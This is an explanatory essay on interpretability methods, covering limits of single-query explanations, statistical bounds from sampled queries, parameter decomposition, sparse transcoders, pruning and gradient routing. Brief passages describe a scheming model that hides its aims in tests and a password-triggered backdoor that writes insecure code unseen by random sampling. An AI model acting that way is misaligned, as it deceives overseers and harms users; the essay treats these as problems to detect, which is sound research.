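To say why a model gave a certain answer, researchers have to explain one query. The natural test is to change the suspected cause, run the same prompt again, and see whether the answer changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish this from showing that a part correlates with a behaviour, or that changing it has some average effect over many prompts. They think a claim about what would have happened in one case needs the strongest evidence, even though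 it is the narrowest of the three. Researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. They still have to decide what to hold fixed, and the disputes about ablation show that this choice can change the result.

To explain how a model does a task, researchers need to test the circuit on the full range of prompts that the task's name suggests, including kinds they didn't use to find it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes circuits that distinguish living things from objects and tests them in three new settings. In every model, the circuits worked well in the second setting and failed in the third. A claim about how a model handles animacy should therefore name the settings tested.

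"The model never does X" concerns every possible input. A single counterexample refutes it, but no number of explained queries can prove it.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A common pattern was generalising from a single dataset. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which they treated as causal but some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues don't conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

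### Three hundred queries without a bad mechanism

Explained queries can't prove that a model never does something, but a random sample can limit how often it happens. Suppose researchers draw 300 queries at random from those that users send, explain every answer, and find no sign of some bad mechanism, such as flattering the user instead of using the evidence. If a fraction $p$ of all queries involve the mechanism, the probability of missing it 300 times is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

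$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. In general, the limit for $n$ clean queries is close to $3/n$.

For a service that answers a million queries a day, 1% is 10,000 answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million explained queries. Lindsey and colleagues say that reading an attribution graph takes one or two hours, so 300 graphs would take one person roughly two to four months of full-time work, and 3 million would take at least 1,500 years.

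The limit of 1% also assumes that an explanation always reveals the mechanism when it is there. If an explanation reveals it with probability $s$, the limit rises to about $1\%/s$, so a method that reveals it one time in four gives a limit of about 4%. Researchers also can't leave out the queries they failed to explain, because the rest would no longer be a random sample of what users ask. The bad mechanism might be concentrated in the queries that are hardest to explain.

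A random sample of ordinary queries can put an upper limit on how often the mechanism acts in ordinary use, but not on how often it acts on inputs chosen to trigger it. Imagine a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain password. If ordinary users never type the password, no random sample of their queries will reveal the behaviour, however large, but an attacker who knows the password can trigger it every time. To find the password, researchers would have to search for unusual inputs or study parts of the model that ordinary queries don't use.

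Random sampling could also show how much of a model's behaviour known mechanisms cover. Researchers could draw 300 new prompts and check automatically whether at least one known circuit reproduces each answer. If every prompt passed, the same arithmetic would give an upper limit of about 1% on the share of prompts whose answers no known circuit reproduces. Rai and colleagues ran a related check, scoring each held-out prompt using whichever of their groups' circuits did best on it. The weakness is that adding circuits raises the chance that one matches an answer by luck, as with best-of-N sampling.

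### Arguments for the whole and for the part

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that Barez and colleagues attribute to Gao (2025), sets full understanding of neural networks as the goal. One reason to study the whole model is that a scheming model, which hides its real aims from its developers, could behave just like an honest one in every test. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. People who understand why a method works can tell which changes might break it.

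According to the essay, neurons and connections picked at random from the whole network in OpenAI's sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits the researchers isolated. Readable circuits are therefore a poor guide to how readable the rest of the model is. This is a reason to assess the whole model, or at least to sample parts from all over it.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests. A commenter on the essay objects that people can't hold that much detail in their heads. The commenter adds that limiting the goal to one question at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a perfect answer would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong. These objections count against the goal of full understanding, but the second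 also means that an explanation of one query can't be certain.

One reason to assess a model in parts is practical. Barez and colleagues describe detailed analysis of frontier models as expensive and sometimes intractable, so waiting for a complete account could mean having no explanation of the models people use now. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues took the pragmatic position in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks. By that standard, an explanation of one kind of answer is worth having if it helps someone predict or correct such answers.

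Rai and colleagues add a scientific reason for choosing smaller units. If a model uses several mechanisms for one task, a single account of the task may fail to distinguish them, and a mechanism that serves only a few prompts may barely affect the average. They want to define a circuit's range by which prompts the model handles in the same way, not by a task label that researchers chose beforehand.

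Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatic position by arguing that success on a test task counts only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They point to classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed. The objection is strong when someone uses a few explained answers to vouch for a model in general, but much weaker when the question is why the model gave one particular answer, because that explanation does not have to hold for other prompts.

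In practice, the two camps differ less than their goals suggest. Gao proposes training a sparse model to match an existing one on a narrow set of prompts, which would be a partial assessment by a more rigorous method. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether small explanations might together cover all the relevant data, even if no single one does. The entity-binding results are compatible with this, since circuits for neighbouring box positions transferred better than circuits for distant ones. Each explanation would then need a stated range of prompts and a way to tell when a new prompt falls outside it.

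## Splitting all the parameters so that few act on each query

Small explanations can add up to an account of the whole model only if they use the same parts. Circuits found one at a time come from separate searches, so they may not share parts. In parameter decomposition, researchers instead split the model's weights into parts once, so that only a few parts matter for any one input. The full set of parts then describes the model, and the few that matter for an input describe how the model answers it.

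Splitting the parameters this way assumes that a network uses different weights on different inputs, which is plausible. For example, weights have no effect if they read a direction in which the current activation is zero, or if they lead into a neuron that stays inactive.

*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* was the first method in this line. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* as a kind of "model unmerging", as if training had merged many specialised models into one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* was less sensitive to its settings and could handle slightly larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, introduced the newest method, adversarial parameter decomposition, in *Interpreting Language Model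 Parameters* (2026). It is the first of the three that researchers have applied to a full language model.

### Parts, importance values and masks

The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction, $V_c$, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a model that stores features in superposition may perform more operations than it has dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture.

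A second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ at every token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that one can remove it without changing the output. The importance limits how far a test may turn the subcomponent down. The test multiplies it by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

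so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays on, one with 0.3 can take any strength from 0.3 to 1, and one with 0 can take any strength at all. Since the importance values differ between positions, the masked model has different weights at each token.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise five terms:

$$\beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

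The first two measure how far the masked model's predictions move from the original's. The first uses masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, and the second uses random masks. The third adds up the importance values, each raised to a power, which favours marking few subcomponents as important. The fifth keeps the remainder small.

The fourth term is there because one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs if the model never needs both at once. Suppose a subcomponent is important at 500 positions in a batch, half of them for each job. Splitting it in two doesn't change the third term, since the total is still 500. The fourth term is roughly $s \log_2(1+s)$ for a subcomponent that is important at $s$ positions, so the split lowers it from about 4,480 to about 3,990 for two subcomponents with 250 positions each. Training therefore favours the split.

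### Removing parts in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever of the unimportant subcomponents one removes, wholly or partly. This is a stricter check on the importance values than removing all those subcomponents together. If two subcomponents push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The simpler check could therefore mark both as unimportant, while the stricter one counts both as important.

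A decomposition that explains nothing can also pass the simple check. The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a hypothetical decomposition with a separate part for every input in the training data. Each part contains whatever weights reproduce the model's output on that input and is marked as important only there, so running the right part alone always gives the right output. The parts form a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the model, and it is useless on new inputs. The decomposition fails the stricter check because parts made for other inputs interfere when some of them are left on.

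If a decomposition passes the stricter check, running the parts that explain one answer together with the parts that explain another should still give both answers. This would also let researchers combine explanations of single queries into explanations of wider behaviour.

There are far too many combinations to test, so training samples them. Random masks rarely hit the worst combinations, so the method adds an adversary, an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the masks in the direction that most damages the predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without it, an adversary could later find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

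### Ten thousand parts, 205 at a time

The test model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, or 42% of the total. They did not decompose the large table that turns tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions, so "all the parameters" in this section refers only to those in the 24 matrices.

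Training started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 live ones, which have an average importance above one in a million. At an average token position, 205 of the live subcomponents (2.1%) had an importance above zero. The second layer has 848 live subcomponents and uses about 19 at a time, while the last layer has 3,472 and uses 92.

Many subcomponents have roles that are easy to state. In the second layer, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Together they make the model attend from "is" back to "it", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is likely". This mechanism is crude, since it also attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

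A subcomponent can span several attention heads. One head in that layer mostly attends to the previous token, but other heads also do so to some extent, and a single pair of query and key subcomponents produces much of this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. A circuit that treats heads as nodes would split this one operation across several nodes.

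The same pair shows a limit of the method. Its two subcomponents are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. The method separates parts by the positions where they are important, so it has little information for separating parts that are important almost everywhere. According to a reply under the LessWrong announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble telling circuits apart if the model used all of them at every position.

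Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subcomponents with transcoder features in three ways. One was intruder detection with a language model as judge. The subcomponents scored about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, and better than features from transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. Both results depend on ignoring importance values below 0.1, and the subcomponents scored much lower when these values were included. The researchers defend the cut-off by arguing that such low values contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions.

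For the second comparison, the researchers replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given number of active parts, the decomposition worsened predictions less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, whether active parts were counted per matrix, per reconstructed layer or by the number of parameters involved. However, this measure favored the decomposition, which had trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained on the output of each layer. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead. It still performed better than the transcoders when the researchers trained the methods on one objective and tested them on another.

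The third comparison concerns feature splitting. A transcoder with a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on how many the researcher allows. At the extreme, it could have one feature for every input, which would make it a lookup table. Transcoders given from about 4,000 to 32,000 features used nearly all of them each time. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half, one, two or four times the original number available. This total is lower than 9,972 because the experiment counted only subcomponents that became active at least once per million tokens. Reconstruction quality and the number of subcomponents in use at each position also stayed about the same.

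The stable count is the paper's best evidence that the parts belong to the model and aren't an artefact of the settings. It isn't proof, since a method could settle on the same wrong number every time, but it matters because size comparisons mean little when the researcher can choose the number of parts.

### What the short list leaves out

The 205 subcomponents don't reproduce the model very well. For each mask, the table shows the loss on new text and the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had the same loss. Every row except the first excludes the remainder $\Delta$.

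| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important subcomponents running, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, so the model gives the right token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average. Measuring in compute makes such differences look large, because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. Even a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to training with 18% less compute. But the subtler abilities would probably come from the improvements late in training, and the important subcomponents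 alone lose a good part of those improvements.

Bushnaq and colleagues found one comparable figure, the 10% recovered by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They decomposed a whole model, but a far smaller one, and they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. They also say that it would be trivial to get near-perfect scores in the lower rows by training for them directly. The scores would then be a weak check again, one that a lookup table passes.

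The adversary moves the predictions much further from the original model's. The researchers tested this by letting it adjust the masks on unimportant subcomponents for different numbers of steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the tokens the original model predicts get a little under half their original probability, again on a geometric average. At 25, they get less than a ten-billionth of it. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroys the model's predictions, and an adversary with enough steps can find those combinations.

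Finding the parts also takes a lot of compute. The importance network has eight layers, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being explained. It was trained on 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model. Training this network alone took roughly twice the compute used to train the model, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Unlike a circuit search, which is repeated for every query, this training happens only once, but nobody has yet shown how the compute it needs grows with model size.

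### Six parts or 150 for one pronoun

Hundreds of subcomponents are active even on a short prompt, so the researchers prune further to explain a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The web version of the paper describes two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction. One used random and adversarial masks, and the other removed every subcomponent it didn't keep. The table shows the probability of "her" when the result of each search was tested with three kinds of mask.

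| Search | Subcomponents | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents would count as a successful explanation by the tests that most circuit research uses. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. Together they also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

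The six do only part of the computation, though. They raise the probability of "her" well above what the full model gives it, apparently because they leave out the parts that support other words. The researchers think the same problem is likely wherever people look for subnetworks by masking without an adversary, as much of the literature does. Gao and colleagues found their circuits this way, and Wu and Barez also tested theirs without an adversary.

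Those circuits can still be correct, because the choice of ablation is part of the task a circuit explains, as Miller and colleagues argued, and nobody claimed that these circuits would survive arbitrary partial removals. The search may also have kept some of the 150 subcomponents only to block combinations that would never occur in ordinary use. Still, the result means that the same prediction can need six parts or 150, depending on how the other parts may be ablated.

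The larger graphs at least share some subcomponents across prompts. For "The prince lost his crown", the search with adversarial masks kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt at the same positions. The shared ones include the path from "lost" to a pronoun but not the path that carries femaleness. Explanations of single queries need this kind of reuse to combine into a broader explanation.

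### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A model may hold many circuits in superposition and use only a few at a time. The unused circuits add noise that mostly cancels, but an unrestricted adversary could remove every circuit that pushes the output down and leave those that push it up. This would ruin the output even if the decomposition were sensible, much as worst-case errors weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs.

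The adversary in their evaluation therefore has to use the same settings on every text in a batch, which makes it hard to exploit noise in any one text. Their example is someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology by removing the relevant subcomponents. That person wants the model to behave as before on other topics, and a deletion chosen for its effect on biology is unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text.

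Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals people would realistically perform, and on which inputs, and requiring the decomposition to be robust to those.

This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results above. The adversary that pushed the divergence to 25 was the restricted one, whose settings had to work on 128 texts at once, so noise peculiar to one text can hardly explain the result. The researchers suspect that much better robustness is possible, and say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations. The standard is also little help to anyone who needs to show that certain parts played no role in an answer, because they can't list in advance the combinations that would matter.

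The researchers tried one realistic edit, on a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete the face with an "o", for surprise. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in text generally. They chose this task because the model has a few subcomponents that deal almost only with emoticons. The result therefore shows that such edits can work, but not how often they would.

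### The length of the whole description

A list of 205 parts is short only for a reader who already has a description of the parts. A fair measure of size should count that description once, and then count what it takes to say which parts are active at each position. If every selection of 205 from 9,972 is equally likely, naming one takes

$$\log_2 \binom{9972}{205} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ bits},$$

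and describing $n$ positions takes

$$L(n) = L_{\text{parts}} + 1{,}440\,n.$$

The first term is large. A subcomponent consists of two vectors, with 1,536 numbers in total for an attention matrix and 3,840 for a feed-forward matrix. The 9,972 live subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the original matrices contain 28 million. The decomposition probably doesn't shorten the description of the model by much, and may lengthen it. Its benefit is that a reader needs only about 2% of the parts at a time.

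The lookup table, by contrast, has a new part for every position. On the generous assumption that one small subcomponent is enough each time, each new part takes about 24,600 bits at 16 bits per number. The shared parts take up to 613 million bits, so the table is shorter for up to about 26,000 positions, or some 50 texts of the length used in training. By a million positions, the table takes about 25 billion bits and the shared parts about 2 billion.

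Scoring explanations one position at a time would always favor the table, which needs one part where the decomposition needs 205. Scoring this way is risky because the smallest explanation of each answer can be one that works only for that answer. A collection of such explanations records the model's answers without showing how the model produces them.

Wu and Barez's query circuits use only the model's own edges and add no new weights, so they aren't lookup tables in this strict sense. But specifying which 5,000 of the 386,713 edges to use takes about 38,500 bits, while specifying the answer to a four-option question takes only two. With that much freedom, a search can match the answer by accident, as Drori's did with a nonsense rule. The search has less freedom if the same parts have to work for many prompts, or if the answer has to stay the same when everything outside the circuit changes.

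Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar count to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. If there are $k$ groups, group $i$ contains $r_i$ subcomponents, and the model needs it at $s_i$ positions, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right).$$

The logarithm is the length of the message needed to name a group to a reader who already has the full list. The other term is the length needed to send the group's contents to a reader who has only this one explanation. The setting $\alpha$ therefore determines how much weight the reader of a single answer gets relative to the reader of the whole model. The researchers didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the groups, because they found most subcomponents readable without them.

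These counts include only the bits needed to describe which weights the model used. Those weights act through neurons that combine several inputs nonlinearly, and describing that computation takes more bits. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the weights a proxy, and say that no general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists.

### Connections that stay the same for every input

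Even with a shared list of parts, a reader of the decomposition needs a new graph for every prompt. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post describing early-stage work, tries to fix the graph as well. It builds a replacement model from cross-layer transcoders and sparse autoencoders, in which every feature depends on only a few earlier ones. If $a$ is the list of earlier features' activity and $W$ holds the strengths of their direct effects on later features, the later activity is roughly

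$$\sigma\big((M \odot W)\,a\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that training learns. A zero cuts the connection between two features for all inputs. Which features are active still varies from token to token, but the wiring doesn't, so someone could study a feature's inputs once and reuse what they learned.

A replacement model trained only to give the right outputs might compute them differently from the original model. To prevent this, training also runs the same features on the original model's activations and penalises differences between the two runs.

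The author trained this on Pythia-70M, which has six layers and is about the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The reconstruction improved as features were allowed more connections, but it stayed poor, partly because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Many features never became active. Some connections made sense, such as a feature for biographies drawing on features for words like "university", but others linked features with no obvious relation.

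Feature splitting undid much of the benefit. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features that responded to "of" in different contexts, when one general feature for "of" would have been enough. The author expects features to be clearly easier to read only with fewer than about 20 connections, and doubts that these features yet give much more insight than ordinary ones.

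A better dictionary may not solve this. The post cites an argument by Bushnaq that a model can use a broad direction such as "animal" in one place and a narrow one such as "elephant" in another. If a dictionary contained both, adding up its features to rebuild an activation would count the elephant twice. Parameter decomposition doesn't have quite the same problem, because its parts add up to the weights rather than the activations.

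The replacement model, like an attribution graph, takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't be used to explain them. Parameter decomposition splits the attention matrices, which is its clearest advantage here. If the fixed wiring could be made both sparse and accurate, it would be more useful to someone who wants to understand the whole model, because they would only have to read it once.

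## Carving out a smaller model and comparing it with the original

rrenaud's proposal to run and interpret a small part of a model by itself works only if a network's skills come apart. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether they do in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They wanted small models with one strong skill, which would be cheaper to run and might also be safer and easier to understand.

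### Narrow skills that need broad training

The simplest way to get a narrow model is to train a small one on narrow data and skip the carving. Michaud and colleagues designed a task on which this fails. The input is a string of ones and zeros with four control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit has its own group of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must say whether its group contains an odd number of ones, which is the group's parity. When all four are on, it must give the parity of all 16 bits. If $p_j$ is the parity of group $j$, the answer is

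$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4.$$

The parity of 16 bits is very hard to learn directly, because flipping any one bit reverses the answer and no smaller set of bits provides any information about it. A network that already computes the four group parities only has to combine those four values.

The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on all five tasks in equal proportion. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the 16-bit task, typically needing fewer than 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on only the 16-bit task, and none learned it within two billion examples. Of 40 networks with a single hidden layer trained on all five tasks, 19 learned the 16-bit task, and they learned it much more slowly. This fits the idea that one layer computes the group parities and the next combines them.

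Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large body of text. But when a hard skill does depend on simpler ones, a developer may have to train a broad model first and then extract a narrow model from it.

### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

Cutting a network down to one skill would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is so, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first family's combined task. Accuracy on that task soon fell, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have retained some of the mechanism. They had often retained some of the second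 family's mechanism too, because a little more training could often restore part of that skill even after the researchers had pruned as far as the first task allowed. The two skills were more entangled with some random starting weights than with others.

A change to the training objective separated them better. The researchers trained the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty called the group lasso:

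$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty is the sum of the groups' lengths, so training can reduce it by shrinking all of a neuron's weights to zero. A penalty on single weights might instead leave every neuron with a few nonzero weights. After 10,000 steps, the network's wiring diagram had gone from dense to visibly sparse. The researchers could remove more neurons than before without losing the first task, and they could no longer recover the second family's skill at any level of pruning.

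On more natural tasks, they compared pruning with training a small model from scratch and with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output probabilities. The first task was recognising handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. At a given model size, pruning a large digit classifier took fewer examples than either alternative. Pruning also reliably produced models with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that met the 97% target, which the other methods could not do consistently.

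The second task was predicting Python code with Llama-3.2-1B. Removing neurons raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python brought it back down. The group lasso made the model more tolerant of pruning, though pruning and retraining without it seemed more efficient. For a given size and loss, pruned models needed much less data than models trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. That comparison doesn't count the data Meta used to train the original Llama model, so it applies to someone who already has that model.

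After a moderate amount of retraining, Llama models with random components removed did as well as those with the lowest-scoring components removed, as ranked by attribution. Llama doesn't seem to have separate "Python" neurons, or at least attribution scores didn't find them. The result complicates rrenaud's proposal, because much of the small model's ability to predict Python may come from reorganisation during retraining, and an explanation of the small model may not describe how the original does the task.

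Michaud and colleagues did not measure whether any of the pruned models were easier to interpret. They did not look for circuits in the models or ask anyone to predict their behaviour, and their closest evidence is the sparser wiring diagram. They write that they "hope" a network's computation on a particular task will reduce to something less complex. Zhang's pruned and retrained image classifiers are a reason not to assume this, because their circuits had fewer weights but slightly more nodes. Michaud and colleagues also did not test the digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks, so nobody knows what else those models can still do.

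They suggest that how well carving works depends on what a general model's ability consists of. If it is a large collection of task-specific circuits, one should be able to transfer the relevant ones. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, it may not be possible to make a narrow model as strong as the general one.

### Separating the parts during training

In *What if interpretability is a spectrum?*, rrenaud blames ordinary training for the difficulty, because "Gradients smear knowledge everywhere". rrenaud proposes classifying the training data in advance. Developers would derive categories from users' queries to a frontier model, and software would tag each training example with them. During training, each example would activate only a base model and the components that match its tags. A Python example would therefore update the base model and the Python components, but not the New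 Jersey component.

Many current models already activate only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for it, which is zero for every expert the router didn't pick. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) includes a short proof that if an expert is never active on some set of data, its gradient from that data is exactly zero. So rrenaud is right that training can't spread knowledge into inactive components. An ordinary router learns its own choices, however, and rrenaud would have the tags make them. Cloud and colleagues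 describe a precedent from 2021, a language model with one expert per layer for each domain of text. Disabling a domain's expert gave something close to a model that had never trained on that domain.

The weak point is the base model, which is active on every example and so is updated by every example. Nothing in the scheme stops it from learning about New Jersey. A large base could absorb most of the knowledge meant for the components, but with a small one, each component would have to learn grammar separately. The parity experiments also suggest that if a hard skill builds on simpler skills with different tags, its component can learn from those skills only if the base holds them too.

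Gradient routing keeps the whole network active and controls only which parameters learn from which examples. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros chosen for the current example, the layer passes on

$$m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals $a$, so the mask has no effect on the answer. It affects only the updates, which flow back through the entries where $m$ is 1.

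Cloud and colleagues tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They let images of 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 only the other 16, with a penalty that favoured small values. To check the separation, they trained extra decoders that were each given one half of the 32 numbers. The decoder given the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. This test is demanding because compression learned from only five of the digits normally keeps enough information for a decoder to rebuild the other five quite well.

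The method also seems to tolerate incomplete tags, which matters because nobody could tag a frontier model's training data perfectly. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. Afterwards, the output directions for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" were also among those closest to that entry, although no one had routed those words. They call this absorption. *Beyond Data Filtering* suggests that it happens because, once a region starts to hold some kind of knowledge, untagged examples of that kind produce larger updates there than elsewhere.

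In their main language-model experiments, Cloud and colleagues collected one unwanted capability in a small region of the model and deleted that region. In one experiment, they added neurons to a small model, routed words from stories about forests to them, and removed them after training. rrenaud needs the opposite, a model that still works after almost everything except one topic's components is removed. A region that holds everything the model has learned about forests could also be as tangled inside as the original model.

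MONET, another mixture-of-experts design, has about 260,000 experts in each layer, so each can be very specialised. It builds them by pairing each of 512 half-experts of one kind with each of 512 of another, which keeps the number of parameters close to an ordinary model's. Its developers could switch off the experts for one academic subject or programming language with little effect on others, and they present experts that respond to US states or to Bayesian statistics. They don't say how many of the experts are as clear as these. MONET computes all its experts for every token and then weights the results, so it lacks the computational savings that rrenaud hopes would justify the work.

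### Are experts easier to interpret than dense layers?

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, even when both had the same number of active and total parameters. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They took 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or pieces of LaTeX code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each from the activity of only $k$ neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron more or less stands for the concept. Single-neuron classifiers often did almost as well as possible on experts, but did much worse on dense models of similar active size. The advantage grew as routing became sparser. A mixture-of-experts model with about a billion active parameters also beat a dense model from the same family with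 seven billion parameters in total, so total size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison favours experts in two ways, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best layer of each model and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the best expert in that layer. One of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers of 128 experts, so the best expert is chosen from 6,144 candidates, compared with a few dozen layers in a dense model. Each expert's classifier also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If a concept's 5,000 tokens were spread evenly, each expert would get about 300, with a quarter of them held out for testing. The best of several thousand scores, each based on about 75 tokens, will tend to be high partly by luck. The filtering may also make the concept easier to detect, since the router has already partly sorted the tokens.

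Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, got the opposite result for a different part of the layer. They measured the numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, where Herbst and colleagues measured neurons inside the experts. A language model described each of these output coordinates from 20 passages and rated how well the description fitted 20 others. The researchers also rated the same passages with a description borrowed from another coordinate. If $r$ is the rating with the right description and $q$ the rating with the borrowed one, the score is

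$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q},$$

which is 0 when the right description does no better than a borrowed one.

| Model | Loss | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 103.5 million | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 363.7 million | 0.268 |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 274.2 million | 0.523 |

The standard experts scored worse than the dense layers. In a standard layer, every selected expert writes to all 768 coordinates and the layer adds up the results, so the outputs can get mixed together even when each expert has a clear role. In the new design, each expert reads the whole input but writes to only one coordinate. The new design scored slightly higher than features from sparse autoencoders trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489 on the same test.

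The wide-expert and dense models are comparable in some respects, with similar losses and nearly the same computation per token, but the wide-expert model has 2.6 times as many parameters. The standard model is harder to compare with them, because it predicts text considerably better and might need more complicated coordinates to do so. The scores also come from only one trained model of each type.

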